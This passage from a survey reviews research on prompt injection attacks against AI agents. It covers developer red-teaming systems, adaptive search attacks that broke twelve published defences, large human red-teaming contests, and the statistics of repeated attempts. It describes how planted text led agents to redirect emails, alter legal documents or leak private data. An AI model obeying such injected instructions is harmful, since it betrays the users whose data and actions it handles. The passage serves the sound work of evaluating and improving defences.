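Here $u_i$ is a user's request, $d_i$ is that user's private data, and $S$ is 1 if the model sends the data to the attacker and 0 otherwise. GPT-Red instead tailors an attack to one task. A universal attack is more dangerous because a criminal could send it to millions of people, but it is also harder to find, so the two companies' success rates are not comparable.

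Many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacks its methods had found. Shi and colleagues report that this made the model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its other abilities, contrary to a common belief about adversarial training. They don't consider such training enough, because nobody can list every possible attack, and they recommend further protection in the software and hardware around the model.

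A newer study from Google DeepMind supports that caution. By late 2026, attacks written by people for a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. To test whether this meant the problem was solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026) built an attacker from several teams of AI agents. The agents in a team share notes and can see the best attacks found so far, and each team starts from a strategy that may have worked before. The store of strategies grows as the search finds new ones, much like an archive.

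The attacker's goal here was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, whereas most tests ask the attacker to cause harm. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the model record someone's vital signs. A model might refuse a harmful order because it recognises the harm, even if it has mistaken the attacker's words for a legitimate instruction. Harmless goals isolate this mistake. They may also exaggerate the danger, since a model that follows a harmless order might still refuse a harmful one. However, an attacker could sometimes build a harmful plan out of harmless steps.

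The strongest versions of the attacker still succeeded against the most robust Gemini models, which ran without the safeguards used in Google's products. Openly available models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, resisted attacks poorly despite high scores on tests of general ability. Every target became easier to attack as the attacker became more capable. A defence that works against this year's attackers may therefore become less effective as attackers improve.

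Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning against malicious inputs. *GPT-Red* cites the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card as an example of training that rewards a model for resisting collections of attacks from people, other language models and real use. It argues that these collections are small, so a model can overfit to them.

In Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the success of attacks depended heavily on the setting. The attacker was Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan. When Claude worked as a coding agent with text-based tools, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through the screen, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

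Those results come from an attacker that had trained against Claude models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses Shade to test a different company's model, notes this training and advises caution in using Shade to compare models. Shade may be a harder test for Claude than for other models.

### Developers' figures and outside tests

OpenAI has continued to scale up this approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Astra also resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than earlier models did. The attackers in that test had supplied none of Astra's training data, so some of the resistance carried over to unfamiliar methods.

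The same card contains results from Gray Swan, which tested the models on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra. Sol had resisted every human attack in the 2025 collection, but that result was a poor predictor of how it would handle newer attacks.

The two sets of figures also give different impressions of the progress. By OpenAI's measure, failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. Gray Swan's figures need converting first, because they cover 15 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, then

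$$1 - (1-p)^{15} = 0.27 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 2.1\%$$

for Sol, and about 0.6% for Astra. That is an improvement by a factor of 3.5. The independence assumption is crude, and Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards switched on, which may have helped it. But the contrast is what one would expect if a model learns most about the attacker it trains against and somewhat less about attackers in general.

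Other outside tests show larger gaps. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of known injections delivered through connected services such as email. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded against the same model 58% to 59% of the time, depending on the software that ran it. They succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% to 12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the most effective attacks changed the recipient of an email or inserted damaging admissions into legal documents. These may look more like ordinary work than the attacks in OpenAI's older test.

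Low attack success can also have other causes. In the same study, attacks on an open model with 120 billion parameters succeeded only 31% of the time, partly because the model overlooked the text that contained them. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but they still disrupted the user's work, reducing the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 75.0% to 52.6%.

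OpenAI designed GPT-Red, built most of the test scenarios, chose which attacks to leave out of training and wrote the scoring rules. The results also make the models it sells look good. OpenAI understandably won't release GPT-Red because criminals could use it, so outsiders can't repeat the central experiments. Kurakin and colleagues describe the same obstacle across the field, where most developers of strong attackers keep their code and models private.

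Still, OpenAI published several unfavorable results, including the success rates of up to almost 50% and the lack of progress on jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Astra is more robust than Sol in Gray Swan's figures too. This is good reason to believe that the models improved, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. A rate such as 0.05% describes how one attacker performed in OpenAI's own scenarios, not how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

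## Tests by outsiders who adapt to the defence

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to attack the finished model. Outsiders' attacks are independent of the training. An outsider who knows how a defence works can choose any method suited to attacking it, including methods the training attacker never tried. Outsiders can show that a defence has overfitted to known attacks, as new attackers did with the hardened KataGo.

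In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined recently published defences for image classifiers and found that many only seemed to work because of gradient masking. Most of the defences failed once the attacks accounted for the masking. Tramèr and Boneh also found gradient masking on MNIST. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke a newer group of defences, even though the inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

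*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models has neglected this lesson. Many developers test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or run a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences were of four kinds:

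- **Instructions:** extra text tells the model to concentrate on the user's request.
- **Training:** the model practises on examples of attacks.
- **Filters:** a separate model screens text for attacks.
- **Hidden checks:** the system runs a test whose details the attacker is not supposed to know.

For each defence, the team chose the attack it expected to work best. Against simulated agents, this was usually a search based on MAP-Elites, which kept an archive of injections sorted by length and diversity. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the injections, and another model rated the results. The search could query the defended agent up to 800 times in each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo.

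The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each attack succeeded. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Instructions | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
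| Protect AI | Filter | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that every version was secure, even though the search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

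PIGuard gave the most protection on Gemini, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that added instructions provide no extra robustness. The Gemini results support this, but Spotlighting cut the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of that difference may be chance, because the search's results vary considerably between runs.

Against MELON, the search succeeded on a Llama model in 76% of scenarios when the attacker had no information about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew its design. The team noticed no completely new strategies among the attacks that the search found, and the defences had failed against familiar ideas that were worded differently.

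### Defences that had trained on attacks

Three of the twelve defences are models trained on attacks, and they did no better than the other nine. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, also failed in every case the team tried. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, but the search succeeded in 96% of scenarios.

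Training made Meta-SecAlign somewhat harder to break. The median successful search needed 37 queries, compared with 14 for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. This is still a small obstacle, because an automated attack can send hundreds of queries.

A fourth defence, Data Sentinel, uses a hidden check to detect attacks. It comes closer to co-evolution because its developers trained the detector against attacks optimised to evade it. Nasr and colleagues' attacker still got past it in every case and made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The attacker made almost no progress early in its training, then found a few partly successful attacks and improved quickly. An evaluator who stopped early would have judged the defence robust.

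Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to those of image classifiers trained on attacks computed in advance. Those classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training generated new attacks against their current weights. The results are therefore strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but weaker evidence about self-play, because none of the twelve defences was a language model trained alongside an attacker that kept learning.

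### People against automated search

The same team ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents for $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the contestants because it pools many people's efforts and compares them with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The experiment shows that many people together find weaknesses that one search misses, but it does not show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

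In the contest, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The filter probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Contestants earned more points for shorter attacks, so they had a reason to keep submitting variations of one that already worked, which may have raised the success rate.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

A larger contest in 2025 tested the models themselves rather than defences added to them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security.

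To succeed, a contestant's planted text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and usually hide that action from the user in its reply.

Every model failed some of the time. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. These rates look low partly because they count every failed draft as an attempt. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

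The organisers also included Meta's SecAlign-70B, the trained defence that Nasr and colleagues had broken. They saved up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario. They collected 217 against SecAlign and 44 against Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign faced fewer scenarios because it can't process images.

Dziemian and colleagues then tried all 2,679 saved attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. Rainbow Teaming's archives had shown the same asymmetry between the Llama models and Mistral. However, contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so the contest's results may exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

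Successes also accumulated at a roughly constant rate, though not necessarily because people kept finding new weaknesses. One template worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, and the organisers had asked for external filters to be off. But "upper bound" is too strong, because the averages include attempts by beginners and the rule about hiding the action excluded some harmful attacks. A better attacker can exceed these rates, as GPT-Red did when OpenAI reran the contest's scenarios.

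### Newer models and newer contests

Gray Swan has since built benchmarks from newer attacks. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives results for 1,130 saved attacks in 28 scenarios. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported 27.0% for Sol on a different selection of Gray Swan attacks, so the choice of attacks makes a noticeable difference.

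In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a contest called IPI Black, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until early November. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the company's first contest, in 2024, attackers usually broke even the best-protected models within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have since become substantially more robust. He also said that attacks on agents now take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. A fall in success rates between contests could therefore partly reflect a smaller pool of skilled attackers.

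Automated attackers don't have this problem, and they can expose weaknesses that fixed tests miss. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the AI company Reflection describes testing several models with one fixed injection. In the larger of its two tests, the injection never succeeded against Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and succeeded 0.1% of the time against GLM-5.3. Reflection says these results do not measure robustness to attackers who adapt. Kurakin and colleagues' agent teams broke 99 of 100 scenarios against each of these three models.

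The two tests differ in several ways. Kurakin and colleagues allowed up to 320 queries per scenario and gave the attacker harmless goals. Even so, the near-zero attack success rate on the fixed test did not indicate that the models would fail almost completely on the other.

Gemini 4 Argon was much harder to break. Attackers based on older Gemini models succeeded in almost none of the scenarios within 150 queries. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of them within 150 queries and 34% with the full budget. Kurakin and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, so they are outsiders to the other companies' models but not to Gemini.

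### Do repeated attempts exaggerate the risk?

One objection to these tests is that a real attacker would not get hundreds of tries. The number of tries matters a great deal, as it did for Rainbow Teaming's repeated tries at each cell. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

At 0.5% per attempt, it is about 39%.

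Attempts are rarely independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

Such a shortfall can arise because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts succeed at least once in only 43% of scenarios, because more attempts don't help in the second half. Repeating the same text may also add little if the model responds in much the same way each time.

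Learning has the opposite effect. Argon broke 13% of scenarios within 150 queries. From that, the same calculation predicts 26% after 320 queries, but Argon broke 34%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be chance, but it fits the way the agents share notes and build on one another's attempts.

Attackers can also succeed more often when they hold a conversation with a model and react to its replies. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that success rates rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% with conversations against GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. Conversations were less successful than single messages against three Amazon models, so the success rate for conversations can't be estimated by scaling up the single-message rate.

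The objection is weaker when an attacker can practise in private. A criminal might test hundreds of injections on an agent he controls, then send only the best one to a victim. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, attacks that had once beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time, so the victim's agent would face a single attempt with a high chance of success. The tests also don't always need a huge number of queries. In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo experiments, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

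Practising on one agent helps an attacker less if the victim's agent has different tools or instructions, and a provider may close the attacker's account or fix the weakness before he can use it. Contest results are therefore better evidence of whether someone can break a defence than of how often attackers will do so.

Estimating how often attacks will succeed also requires knowing how many arrive. If $n$ attacks each succeed with probability $p$, the expected number of successes is $np$, even when the attempts are not independent. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 items a day and one in 10,000 contains an attack. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attack would succeed about once every 400 days. Across a million such agents, about 2,500 attacks would succeed each day.
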